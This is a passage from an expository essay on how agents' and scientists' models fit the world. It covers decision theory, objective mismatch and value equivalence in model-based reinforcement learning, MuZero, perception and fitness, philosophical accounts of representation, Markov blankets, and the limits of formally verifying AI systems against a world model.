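Probabilities and utilities that fit the small world may therefore differ from those of the grand world. Suppose a commuter gives rain tomorrow a probability of one half. A free taxi ride is worth 20 in the rain and 10 in dry weather, and half a ride is worth half as much in either case. The commuter is then indifferent between half a ride if it rains and a whole ride if it stays dry, because each has an expected value of 5. In a small world where a ride has one fixed value, the same choices still look consistent, but they fit only if rain has a probability of two thirds.

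The wrong figure does no harm as long as the commuter uses it only to choose among taxi rides, but it can mislead someone who uses it to judge a bet that wins £10 if it rains and loses £15 if it stays dry. With a two-thirds probability of rain, the bet seems to gain about £1.67 on average, but with a probability of one half it loses £2.50.

Savage knew about such cases and called a small world a microcosm only if its probabilities match those of the grand world. He admitted that he had no usable criterion for telling when they do, though he thought it unlikely that anyone would be badly misled. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids the mismatch by giving "a ride in the rain" and "a ride in dry weather" separate values, so that every partition leads to the same answer. But the person must then know the average value within each cell, which brings back some of the detail that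 the small world was meant to leave out. Glenn Shafer objected in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that people often construct their preferences while they deliberate, so there may be no settled grand-world ranking for the small world to match. The designer of an artificial agent has an advantage here, because they can at least measure what the agent achieves.

### Objective mismatch

Such measurements show that better predictions don't reliably bring better results. In model-based reinforcement learning, a designer typically trains a model to predict the next state and hands it to a separate planner. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the two stages pursue different objectives:

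training: choose the model parameters θ that maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

control: choose the actions that maximise the expected value of Σ r(s, a)

The training objective does not include the reward r, so an error on the way to the goal counts no more than an equally large error somewhere the agent never needs to go.

Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the models were scored on transitions from expert runs. There was no clear trend when they were scored on transitions from across the whole range of states and actions, so a designer who used that broader test would have learned little about how well the agent would do.

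They also took a cartpole model with a reward of 176, close to that of the expert runs, and searched for changes to its last layer (about 1% of its parameters) that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This search proves only that such models exist. The survey of ordinarily trained models is better evidence that the problem arises in practice, although it covers two simulated tasks and one planning method.

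As a partial remedy, they gave each training example a weight that shrinks with its distance from an expert trajectory. This helped the agent learn cartpole from small datasets, but the method requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance. An agent whose training data lay too close to that trajectory also did worse, because its model failed when random variation pushed the agent off the path.

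### Value equivalence

Another remedy is to train the model on the quantities that planning uses. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Many planners estimate the value v(s) of each state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. They improve a provisional estimate by looking one step ahead under a policy π, an operation known as the Bellman operator:

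𝒯_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that π selects in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. Write 𝒯̃_π for the same operation carried out with a model instead of the real environment. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set Π of policies and a set V of functions, if

𝒯_π v = 𝒯̃_π v  for every π in Π and every v in V.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about what happens. Suppose a faulty lift takes a delivery robot to the first floor half the time and to the third floor the other half. For the robot's current errand, the first floor is worth 0, the second 5 and the third 10. A model in which the lift always stops at the second floor gives the right expected value, 5, although the lift never stops there. Then the robot gets a new errand, emptying bins that are only on the first and third floors, so those floors are now worth 10 each and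 the second is worth 0. The true expected value of taking the lift is now 10, but the model gives 0.

Adding the second errand to V would have ruled this model out. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink as policies and functions are added, and they bound how fast it shrinks. An environment with ten states and two actions has 180 free transition probabilities. Two suitably different policies and five independent functions leave at most 100 dimensions of freedom. Increasing the number of functions to ten, which is enough to span every possible value function, leaves only the true probabilities.

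Value equivalence helps most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues show that the most likely model in a limited class can fail to be value equivalent even when the class contains a value-equivalent model. In experiments on small tasks, including cartpole and a game of catching a falling object, they restricted the models' capacity and trained them on either likelihood or value equivalence. The agents that planned with value-equivalent models did better, especially under the tightest restrictions. But somebody has to choose Π and V before training, and a poor choice brings back the problem of the bins.

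### MuZero

MuZero, the best-known system of this kind, slightly predates the theory. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three learned parts. The first turns past observations, such as the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts from a hidden state how good the position is and which actions are promising. MuZero plans with a tree search over sequences of hidden states.

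To train all three parts together, the designers take a recorded stretch of play, run the model through the same actions for K steps, and compare its predictions with what followed. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the loss at time t is

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ],  k = 0, …, K

where rᵏ, vᵏ and pᵏ are the predicted reward, value and policy after k steps. Their targets are the observed reward u, a value z calculated from later play and later searches, and the policy π that the search produced at that point. In the experiments K was 5. No term compares the hidden state with the screen or with the true state of the game, so the model need not be able to redraw the board.

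At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches using the games' actual rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times the human level, slightly above the best previous system, which used no model. For these fixed tasks, then, a model can support very strong play without being trained to predict observations. According to He and colleagues, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up by Grimm's group, connects this success to the theory by proving that a simplified version of MuZero's loss bounds how far a model departs from a form of value equivalence.

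Training for value equivalence does not guarantee it, though. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on cartpole, a lunar-landing task and the Atari game Breakout, and compared their models with the true dynamics. The models' error in predicted value grew with each step they predicted ahead, even for the agent's own policy. The error was larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take, which are the ones a planner must evaluate correctly to find a better policy.

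To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues then removed the learned suggestions that guide MuZero's search, so that it treated all actions alike, and replaced its value estimates with simulated play inside the model. The unguided search failed completely in the lunar-landing task and in Breakout, though it worked to some extent on cartpole. They conclude that the suggestions save time and also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. MuZero's results are therefore stronger evidence that the whole system works than that its model would work with a planner that searches differently.

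### How researchers choose a target now

Value-based targets are still used when the task is known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-aware model as a "task-relevant misspecification", correct about value even when wrong about observations. Work on general-purpose agents has mostly moved toward broader targets. Zhu aims for high average reward across many environments and tasks, and a designer with that goal cannot list the relevant value functions in advance.

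Zhu distinguishes several kinds of model by what they predict. Observation-space models predict future observations, such as the next frames of a video. Latent-space models predict how a compressed internal representation will change, which can leave out irrelevant detail. World-action models generate future observations and actions together. The choice also depends on the available data. Ordinary videos don't include rewards and usually don't record actions, so they are enough to train a model that predicts observations but not a MuZero-style model.

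A model that must predict everything, down to each leaf on a tree, also has less capacity left for the car ahead, so many designers combine targets. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested such combinations on a suite of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. On levels it had not seen, MuZero scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it also to reconstruct the image raised the score to 0.57, and training it to predict its own future representations raised it to 0.64. The rewards stayed essentially the same from level to level, so the extra targets helped even with the original task. The researchers suggest that in varied environments, reward alone may provide too little information for a model to learn what the task requires.

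According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable for a single task, where a model can safely overfit to the situations its policy produces, but becomes critical once the environment changes.

### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

Cognitive scientists have a parallel dispute about animals. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that natural selection tunes perception to payoffs rather than truth. Their interface theory of perception compares what an animal perceives to the icons on a computer desktop, which help the user act while hiding the machinery underneath. In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues say that perceived objects carry information about the fitness consequences of actions but none about the causal structure of the world.

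Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues illustrate the argument in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To put numbers on this, suppose pools come in four equally common levels of salinity, from 1 (fresh) to 4 (very salty), and the payoffs for laying eggs in them are 0, 10, 10 and 0. The frog can form only two percepts. If these stand for "less salty" (levels 1 and 2) and "more salty" (levels 3 and 4), each has an average payoff of 5, and the frog can do no better than choose at random. If they stand for "good" (levels 2 and 3) and "bad" (levels 1 and 4), a frog that picks a good pool always gets 10. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated evolution, perception of the "good or bad" kind drove out perception that tracked the true quantity.

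*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents this as a theorem, in which a strategy that maximises expected payoff does consistently better than one that first estimates the state of the world. The result depends heavily on how the theorem defines the losing strategy, which picks the most probable state and acts as if it were certain. Suppose pool A has a 60% chance of being worth 6 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, while pool B has a 60% chance of being worth 5 and a 40% chance of being worth 10. The losing strategy chooses A, whose most probable value is higher (6 against 5), even though B has the higher expected value (7 against 3.6). An animal that kept track of all the probabilities would choose B, and would still be representing the world. The example is therefore evidence against ignoring uncertainty more than against representing the world accurately.

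The argument also relies on a single payoff function. Hoffman and Singh (2012) themselves stress that fitness depends on the organism, its condition and the type of action as well as on the world. They take this as a reason why fitness and truth differ, but it also means the payoff of the same pool keeps changing. Berke and colleagues add that the frog may need to eat fly larvae, and that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. If the feeding payoffs for the four levels are 10, 5, 0 and 0, a hungry frog most needs to tell fresh water from very salty water, but it cannot do so if it perceives only "good" and "bad" for eggs.

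Berke and colleagues argue that perception stays largely the same when goals change, so animals generally cannot escape this difficulty by perceiving differently for each goal. For example, someone who knows that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still sees one as longer. In Berke and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, which used a fixed perceptual system, the difference between payoff-tuned and accurate perception gradually disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. Hoffman and Singh had seen no principled reason to expect this, but had left the question open pending a detailed model.

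Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a single-author preprint, offers such a model. For a distribution of tasks f, each of which gives every state w a payoff, the distance between two states is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[ (f(w₁) − f(w₂))² ].

An animal can merge two states without loss exactly when the distance between them is zero, which means that no task in the distribution (beyond a negligible set) distinguishes them. With enough percepts, the best fixed encoding therefore keeps every distinction the tasks require and need not keep any others. A frog that only lays eggs needs just two percepts, because levels 2 and 3 are at distance zero, and so are levels 1 and 4. If it also feeds, all four levels differ and it needs four percepts. Neither task depends on the colour of the pebbles in the pool, so the frog does not need to perceive it.

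Having more goals favours accurate perception only when the perceptual system has enough percepts. If the frog lays eggs and feeds equally often but still has only two percepts, the "good or bad for eggs" grouping remains the best. Its average squared error in estimating payoffs is about 7.8, against 14.1 for "less or more salty". With three percepts, the best grouping merges only levels 2 and 3 and reduces the error to 1.6, and with four the error is zero.

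Dalla Riva obtains the payoff-tuned result when there is only one task, so the two sides are largely describing different conditions. The reply supports accuracy about distinctions that matter to some goal, not a complete picture of reality. It also undermines the broader conclusion that perceived objects reveal nothing about the world's structure. Grimm and colleagues reached a similar result for planners, whose models must approach the truth as the set of value functions grows.

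Another reason to represent the quantity itself is that an animal regulating its own condition needs to know in which direction to correct, an argument Dalla Riva cites from Anderson (2015). A frog that perceives only that a pool is bad cannot tell whether to look for fresher or saltier water.

### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that models should be evaluated by whether they are adequate for a particular use. She says adequacy depends on the user, the method of use, and the circumstances, as well as on how well the model represents its target. It can therefore change while the model and its target stay the same. The rush-hour model is adequate for a driver who only compares the two roads, but not for one with a train to catch. MuZero's model is adequate for a search that follows learned suggestions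 but, in two of the three tasks that He and colleagues tried, inadequate for a search that ignores them.

Calling a model good is incomplete without saying what it is good for, and this matters most when someone reuses the model. Whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose is a question of fact rather than taste. Judging a model by its purpose still leaves open what relation between model and target makes it adequate, which structural and similarity accounts of representation try to explain.

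Anand and colleagues found that a model can perform poorly when reused for new tasks. They trained MuZero on a simulated robot arm with sets of 10 and 45 tasks, such as pushing or picking up objects, and then tested it on tasks with new reward functions. Its success rate fell from 97.6% on the training tasks to 26.5% on the new ones with the smaller set, and from 77.2% to 17.7% with the larger. Also training the model to reconstruct images made almost no difference on the new tasks (25.0% and 18.5% success), although it had helped on new game levels.

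The drop is only partly a failure of the model, because nobody told the agent what the new rewards were. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the arm would first have had to discover what it was supposed to do. Anand and colleagues name this as one possible cause. They also suspect that the training data covered too little outside the original tasks, and that too much of the model's capacity went to features those tasks rewarded. After 10 million further steps on the new tasks, a fifth of the original training, the success rates reached 94.1% and 76.7%. Agents that started from scratch learned more slowly, so the original training still helped.

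## What it means for a model to fit the world

A model can be wrong about its target and still be a model of it. If the wheel-counting robot estimates that it is at 100 m when it is at 98 m, it has still estimated its own position, but wrongly. An account of models therefore has to explain both what makes something a model of a particular target and what makes it accurate. Frigg and Nguyen (2017) surveyed the philosophical work on scientific representation and found several related problems rather than a single one. Several of the accounts below have problems because they use one relation to explain both what a model represents and how accurate it is.

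The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists conditions that any account of representation should meet. The account must explain how people can reach conclusions about a target by reasoning about its model, and it must allow for misrepresentation. It must also give representation a direction, since a photograph of a cracked aeroplane wing represents the wing and not vice versa.

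On the simplest account, a model represents whatever someone stipulates that it represents. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone at the dinner table declares that it does. The declaration establishes that the shaker represents Madagascar and not the reverse, but nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker. If the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and the shaker is to its right, a guest can infer that Madagascar lies to the east. The inference works only because positions on the table match positions on the globe, which the declaration alone did not ensure.

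### Shared structure

Structural accounts hold that a model fits the world solely by matching its structure. A structure is a set of objects together with the relations among them. Suppose a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green. One model of it is three numbered cards with the rule that 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 1.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching f that preserves the relations in both directions:

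x leads to y in the target if and only if f(x) leads to f(y) in the model.

Matching green with 1, amber with 2 and red with 3 is an isomorphism. It stops being one if we match amber with 3 and red with 2, because green leads to amber but 1 does not lead to 3.

A homomorphism needs only the "only if" half, and it may match several objects with one. Suppose the model has just two states, "red" and "not red". Green leads to amber, so the model must allow "not red" to follow itself, as well as allowing each state to lead to the other. The matching is then a homomorphism, but a driver who sees "not red" cannot predict which state comes next. A model with one state, "some colour", which always follows itself, also meets this condition, but it cannot predict which colour comes next.

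The homomorphism test can be too strict. Suppose a fault makes the light jump from green to red once in a thousand changes. Then no matching of the light with the three cards is a homomorphism, although the cards are still an excellent guide. *World model*, a reference page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason), therefore recommends a definition that allows for some error, which could be a number ε. For the faulty light, the probability the cards give for amber after green is off by 0.001. The page also allows for models whose errors can't be ranked, as when one is more accurate about the order of the colours and another about their timing.

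Allowing for error does not settle which target a model represents. A swinging pendulum and a certain electric circuit have the same mathematical structure, so a model that matches one also matches the other. Mathematicians studied curved geometries long before Einstein used them, and if this kind of match, called an isomorphism, were enough for representation, Bernhard Riemann would have discovered general relativity. Isomorphism also holds in both directions, so the target would represent the model too, and a model that got the structure wrong would not count as a representation at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, few structuralists hold that isomorphism alone is enough. Most add a user who proposes that the model and the target match. The user then chooses the target, and the match becomes the standard for judging the model's accuracy.

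### Newman's objection

Three different matchings between the cards and the traffic light preserve the order of the colours, because card 1 can stand for green, amber or red as long as the other cards follow in order. So a driver who knew only that the cards and the light share a structure could not tell whether card 1 means "go".

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that the problem is much more serious, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that science tells us about the structure of the physical world and little else. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. For a kettle, a bridge and a cat, the pairs (kettle, bridge), (bridge, cat) and (cat, kettle) are a relation that gives the three objects exactly the structure of the traffic light. Three objects have nine ordered pairs, hence 2⁹ = 512 relations, and all of them exist whether or not anyone cares about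 them. So if we claim that some relation gives a collection a certain structure, we are claiming only that the collection has enough members.

The claim that the light has the structure of the cards becomes informative when someone independently specifies which relation is meant. "Is followed by, at the next change" picks out one of the 512 relations, and whether the claim is true is then a matter of fact. A purely structural account can't make that choice, because structure doesn't distinguish a relation that matters from an arbitrary list of pairs.

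This is less of a problem for an agent's model than for Russell's physics, because the relation the model has to match is what happens next when the agent acts. The agent encounters that relation whether or not it has the right name for it. But there is still more than one way to choose the states. A pedestrian may count two states of a traffic light and an electrician a dozen states of its relays, and both describe something real. A designer who claims that a model shares the structure of its target therefore has to specify which states and which relation they mean.

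### Similarity in chosen respects

Some good models distort structure as well as leaving things out. Astronomers represent the sun as a perfect sphere, although it is a ball of hot gas with no sharp surface. The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed that a model need only be similar to its target in certain respects and to certain degrees.

Nelson Goodman objected that similarity has the wrong logical form to explain representation. If a map resembles a town, the town also resembles the map, but the town does not represent the map. Everything resembles itself perfectly without representing itself. Any two things are also similar in some respect. A salt shaker and Madagascar, for example, are both smaller than the moon. Counting only relevant respects excludes such comparisons, but it does not turn resemblance into representation. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant crawling over sand happens to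 trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him.

Mauricio Suárez added that the restricted version makes misrepresentation impossible. If a model represents only what it resembles in the relevant respects, a floor plan that omits a wall does not represent the building at all. When a robot using the plan hits that wall, we could not explain the collision by saying that the plan misrepresented the building.

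Giere's later version answers most of this by adding a user who hypothesizes that the model resembles the target in stated respects, for a stated purpose. The hypothesis can be false, so the model can misrepresent the target, and representation runs only from model to target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that only the user's intention now ties the model to its target. That criticism is fair if similarity was meant to explain what a model represents, but similarity can still serve as a measure of accuracy.

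Michael Weisberg developed such a measure from the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity. In a simplified form, it adds up the weights of the features that model and target share and compares them with the weights of the features that only one of them has:

similarity = shared / (shared + only in the model + only in the target)

A schematic underground map shows the order of the stations and the interchanges correctly but gets the distances wrong. A passenger planning a change of trains might give weight 5 each to order and interchanges, and weight 1 each to the map's false distances and the railway's true ones. The features the map gets right then carry 10 of the total weight of 12, for a score of about 0.83. Someone deciding whether to walk to the next station might instead give weight 1 each to order and interchanges, and 10 each to the two sets of distances. The same map then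 scores 2/22, or about 0.09.

Wendy Parker pointed out that models and targets often have similar features without having identical ones. Suppose a robot moves 49 cm per wheel turn. If only identical features count, a model that assumes 50 cm scores no better than one that assumes 5 m. Counting features as shared when they are close enough fixes this, but someone must still decide how close is enough and how much weight each feature gets. The formula is useful for making these judgements of relevance explicit.

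### Inference and the key

Suárez's own account starts from how people use models. A model represents a target only if its use points to that target and a competent user can draw conclusions about the target from it. The conclusions may be false, so the account allows for misrepresentation. Gabriele Contessa objected that this doesn't explain why a model supports any conclusions. Suárez replies that representation has no deeper nature, much as some philosophers hold that there is nothing more to truth than the ordinary use of the word. He may be right, but his reply does little to help someone building a model decide what to put in it.

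Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* (2022) proposes an account called DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The model denotes a target and exemplifies certain features, meaning that it has them under an interpretation and draws attention to them. A key translates these into features that the user imputes to the target. The Phillips-Newlyn machine, for example, models an economy with water in pipes and tanks. Its interpretation equates a litre of water with a sum of money in a model economy, and a key links features of that model economy to features of a real one.

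In Craik's example of the Queen Mary in the test tank, the engineer's conclusions depend on the key as well as the model. Suppose the model hull is a hundredth of the ship's length. For the waves to have the same pattern, speed must grow with the square root of length, so a model moving at 1 m/s corresponds to a ship moving at 10 m/s. The key therefore multiplies lengths by 100 and speeds by 10. An engineer who multiplied both by 100 would reach false conclusions even if the model hull were accurate. Friction scales differently, so the engineer has to correct for it separately.

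The robot's wheel counter also depends on a translation rule, half a metre per turn. When the wheels slip, the count of turns is still correct but the rule is wrong, whether or not anyone is watching. The accounts of Giere, Suárez, and Frigg and Nguyen usually consider a scientist whose intentions help determine what a model is about, but in a robot the wiring can partly determine this. The counter is about this robot's wheels because they drive it, and its reading steers the robot.

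DEKI leaves open whether a given key is good. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that it does not separate justified inferences from unjustified ones, since the engineer with the wrong key also denotes, translates and imputes. With Kareem Khalifa, they have proposed an account that makes justification part of representation. The conclusion must answer a relevant question about the target and follow from the model. The user must have interpreted the model's elements appropriately and taken its values from measurements of the target, and nothing else known may defeat the inference. These demands are sensible for a model that someone intends to rely on, but they are a lot to ask of every model.

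### The loss of reality

Measurement also raises a difficulty. Suppose an ecologist compares a theory of how a deer population grows with a curve drawn through yearly counts. The curve is a data model, a tidied summary of measurements. Even if the theory matches the curve, the ecologist has compared one representation with another, and the comparison seems to leave out the deer themselves. Bas van Fraassen, whose own view invites this complaint, discussed it in 2008 as the "loss of reality" objection.

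His reply is pragmatic. For an ecologist who uses the curve to represent the deer, "the theory fits the curve" and "the theory fits the deer" are the same claim. If the ecologist added "but I doubt that it fits the deer", they would be taking back their own data. The remark resembles "it is raining, but I don't believe it", which nobody can sensibly assert even though it is not a contradiction.

Realists answer that a theory can fit the data and still be wrong about the world, just as it can be raining while I believe it is dry. Suppose an ecologist's observers spot only 80% of the deer, so they count 80, 88 and 97 in successive years when there are really 100, 110 and 121. A theory can fit those counts perfectly and be wrong about the size of the herd. The counts are good enough for someone who wants only the growth rate, about 10% a year, but a warden who orders winter feed for 97 deer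 will leave 24 without any. Van Fraassen is right that the ecologist cannot inspect the herd without relying on data, but his reply does not show that fitting the data is the same as fitting the herd.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson took the worry further in a 1970 lecture in Korzybski's memory. He argued that a paper map records what a surveyor saw, which was already a representation on the retina, and that each further step back leads to another map, never to the territory. He was right about descriptions, because people can compare a description only with something they have perceived or described. But the maps are still connected to the ground. Light from the hillside reached the surveyor's eye, and it would have done so even if nobody had a theory of light.

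The ecologist can detect the missing deer by intervening. A causal connection between the deer and the count is not enough, since a biased count also has causes. Suppose the ecologist releases 20 marked deer and the observers then spot 16 of them. Observers who saw every animal would have spotted all 20, so the ecologist now knows that the counts run low and can estimate by how much. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that manipulating things in this way gives scientists a contact with them that comparing theories with observations does not.

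The ecologist learns the result of the release by looking, so in a sense Bateson's regress starts again. The ecologist must trust the marks and assume that the new deer are as easy to spot as the old ones. But the ecologist chose what to change, and the deer and the forest determined what happened next, whatever the curve predicted. An agent gets the same kind of contact with the world every time it acts, provided it treats a surprising result as evidence about its model.

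### Is a Markov blanket part of the organism?

A robot may store a corridor as a grid of 5 cm squares, but that doesn't mean the corridor is made of squares. The fallacy of reification is assuming that a thing has a feature just because a model of it does. The corridor's floor might be tiled in squares, but the grid is no evidence for that. A long dispute in theoretical neuroscience concerns whether leading researchers have committed this fallacy about the boundaries of living things.

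The boundary in question is a Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of variables joined by arrows. The blanket of a variable x is the smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to estimating it:

P(x | blanket, everything else) = P(x | blanket)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example of Pearl's. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, or when his tinnitus makes him think he does. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. If someone already knows about both, learning about a burglar doesn't help them predict whether John will phone.

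The movement's blanket contains its causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the alarm's other cause (the surge). The surge belongs there because it is a rival explanation for the alarm. Suppose movement and surges occur independently, each on 10% of nights, and the alarm rings whenever either occurs and never otherwise. A ringing alarm raises the probability of movement to 0.1/0.19, about 53%. Learning that a surge occurred lowers it back to 10%.

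Karl Friston and his colleagues gave the blanket a larger role in the free energy principle, a framework in which anything that persists behaves as if it were keeping its own states unsurprising. The principle divides the world into states inside a thing, states outside it and blanket states between them. The variational free energy is

F = D(q ‖ p) − log P(inside, blanket)

Here q is the estimate of the outside that the inside states encode, p is the correct posterior given the thing's own states, and D measures how far q is from p. D is never negative, so F is at least as large as the second term, the surprisal, which is large when the thing is in a state unusual for it.

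In a 2013 paper, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. He took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside and computed their blanket. He classed blanket particles as sensory if the outside directly influenced them, and as active otherwise. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the inside like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues charge that this work starts by treating the Markov blanket as a tool of inference and ends up treating it as a part of the organism. They quote a 2018 paper in which Micah Allen and Friston first use a Markov blanket to describe a boundary and, a page later, make a system's existence depend on conserving that blanket. In a 2019 paper, Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". In the soup, though, the boundary depends on the modeller's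 decisions. Friston chose the number eight, and he built the network from the particles' electrochemical influences, leaving out the Newtonian forces that also act between them.

Their most telling example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine. In a simple network, both are direct causes of that activity, so the hammer lies on the command's Markov blanket and, by Friston's scheme, counts as one of the patient's sensory states. A more detailed network puts the stretched tendon and its nerve signal between the hammer and the spine. The nerve signal then takes the hammer's place on the blanket, so the boundary moves even though nothing about the patient has changed.

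Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They distinguish the scientist's model of a whole system from the estimate of the outside world that the system's internal states encode. In their view, the free energy principle maps those parts of the world that themselves act like maps. A scientist who models a robot's position counter is modelling a model, without confusing the two. They add that the inference is an "as if" description, so a particle need not literally calculate anything. They also grant that people sometimes do reify their models, and that nobody can falsify the principle itself, any more than calculus, although particular models built with it can fail.

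This answers the accusation that the theory must involve confusing the scientist's model with the organism's. It does not answer the objection about the hammer, which concerns where the division between inside and outside lies. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that their talk of maps assumes such a division. If the division is also only "as if", the principle is still a usable modelling tool, but the 2019 claim about real boundaries loses its support.

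Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the principle yields the best possible model given the modeller's knowledge, because it is mathematically equivalent to choosing the probabilities with maximum entropy, those that assume least beyond the known constraints. They think this blurs the line between map and territory. But suppose someone knows only that a die averages 3.5. The maximum-entropy model gives all six faces equal probability. A trick die that shows only threes and fours, equally often, has the same average. If the die is the trick one, the model is wrong about it, even though it is the best available given what the person knows. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that most of the work lies in specifying the right model for a particular system.

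Bruineberg and colleagues therefore make the stronger case on their main point, that the mathematics of blankets does not by itself locate a physical boundary. But a realist who supplies further premises may still be right, and the hammer example does not show that organisms lack real boundaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further, arguing that Friston's blankets fail to do what their proponents want even as a theoretical construct. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to the sharp division between treating a blanket as a mere instrument and treating it as real, and propose a continuum instead.

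One way to place a blanket on that continuum is to intervene on the system. Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers already take physical systems apart by using networks as maps to guide their interventions. A researcher could hold a robot's camera and motor signals fixed, change the street around it and check whether anything inside the robot changes. If nothing does, over many different changes to the street, the sensors and motors form a real boundary for those influences, no matter who drew the diagram. If the afternoon sun heats the casing and slows the processor, the diagram has left out a path by which the environment affects the inside of the robot.

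## Testing the fit before and during use

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a designer cannot use a mathematical proof to test whether an agent's model fits the world before putting the agent to use. His main example dates from 5 October 1960, when the new American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because international tension was fairly low, the system was only recently in service, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The warning was false. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to the station, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

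Smith asks whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm. Such a proof relates a specification, which describes what should happen, to a program, which describes how to make it happen. For a milk round, the specification might require one delivery at each shop over the shortest total distance, while the program lists the streets and turns. The proof shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Smith thinks computer scientists should call this relative consistency rather than correctness.

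A specification can fail to express what its author wanted. If it asks for two numbers whose product is 14, a program that always answers 1 and 14 is provably correct. Forbidding the number 1 still allows −1 and −14. An author who notices such a mistake can fix it. The more serious problem is that the program and the specification rely on the same model of the world, which the proof does not test. If that model contains missiles but no moon, the designers can prove that the alarm sounds exactly when the radar signals match the model's description of an attack, but that proof would not have prevented the false alarm on 5 October.

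Model theory, a field of logic, studies how descriptions relate to models. Smith pointed out that nobody had a comparable theory of how models relate to the world. The philosophical accounts of representation partly explain that relation, but none gives a designer a procedure for certifying that a model fits the world.

Smith thought proofs had some use, because anyone who tries to write one has to state their assumptions and often finds mistakes while doing so. But people mostly trust software because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and nobody could test a missile defence that way. He thought a simulated attack was no substitute, because the simulation is also built from a model and tests the program only against that model.

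This is slightly too strong, because recordings from a real radar may contain things that nobody thought of. Enough recordings from Thule would have included the rising moon. They would not have included an attack, though, so testing the program on them could have revealed a false alarm but not a failure to detect missiles.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip safety-critical AI systems with quantitative guarantees. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. The paper therefore also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible,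 to err on the side of caution. The verifier does not check whether the model meets these requirements.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the machine to reject dangerous sequences. A verifier could prove that the machine never makes anything the model classes as dangerous. If the model overlooks a toxin, the proof is still valid, and the machine will make the toxin if someone orders it. They acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

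They anticipate the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Their first reply is that the model should represent its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps should then be safe in the world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

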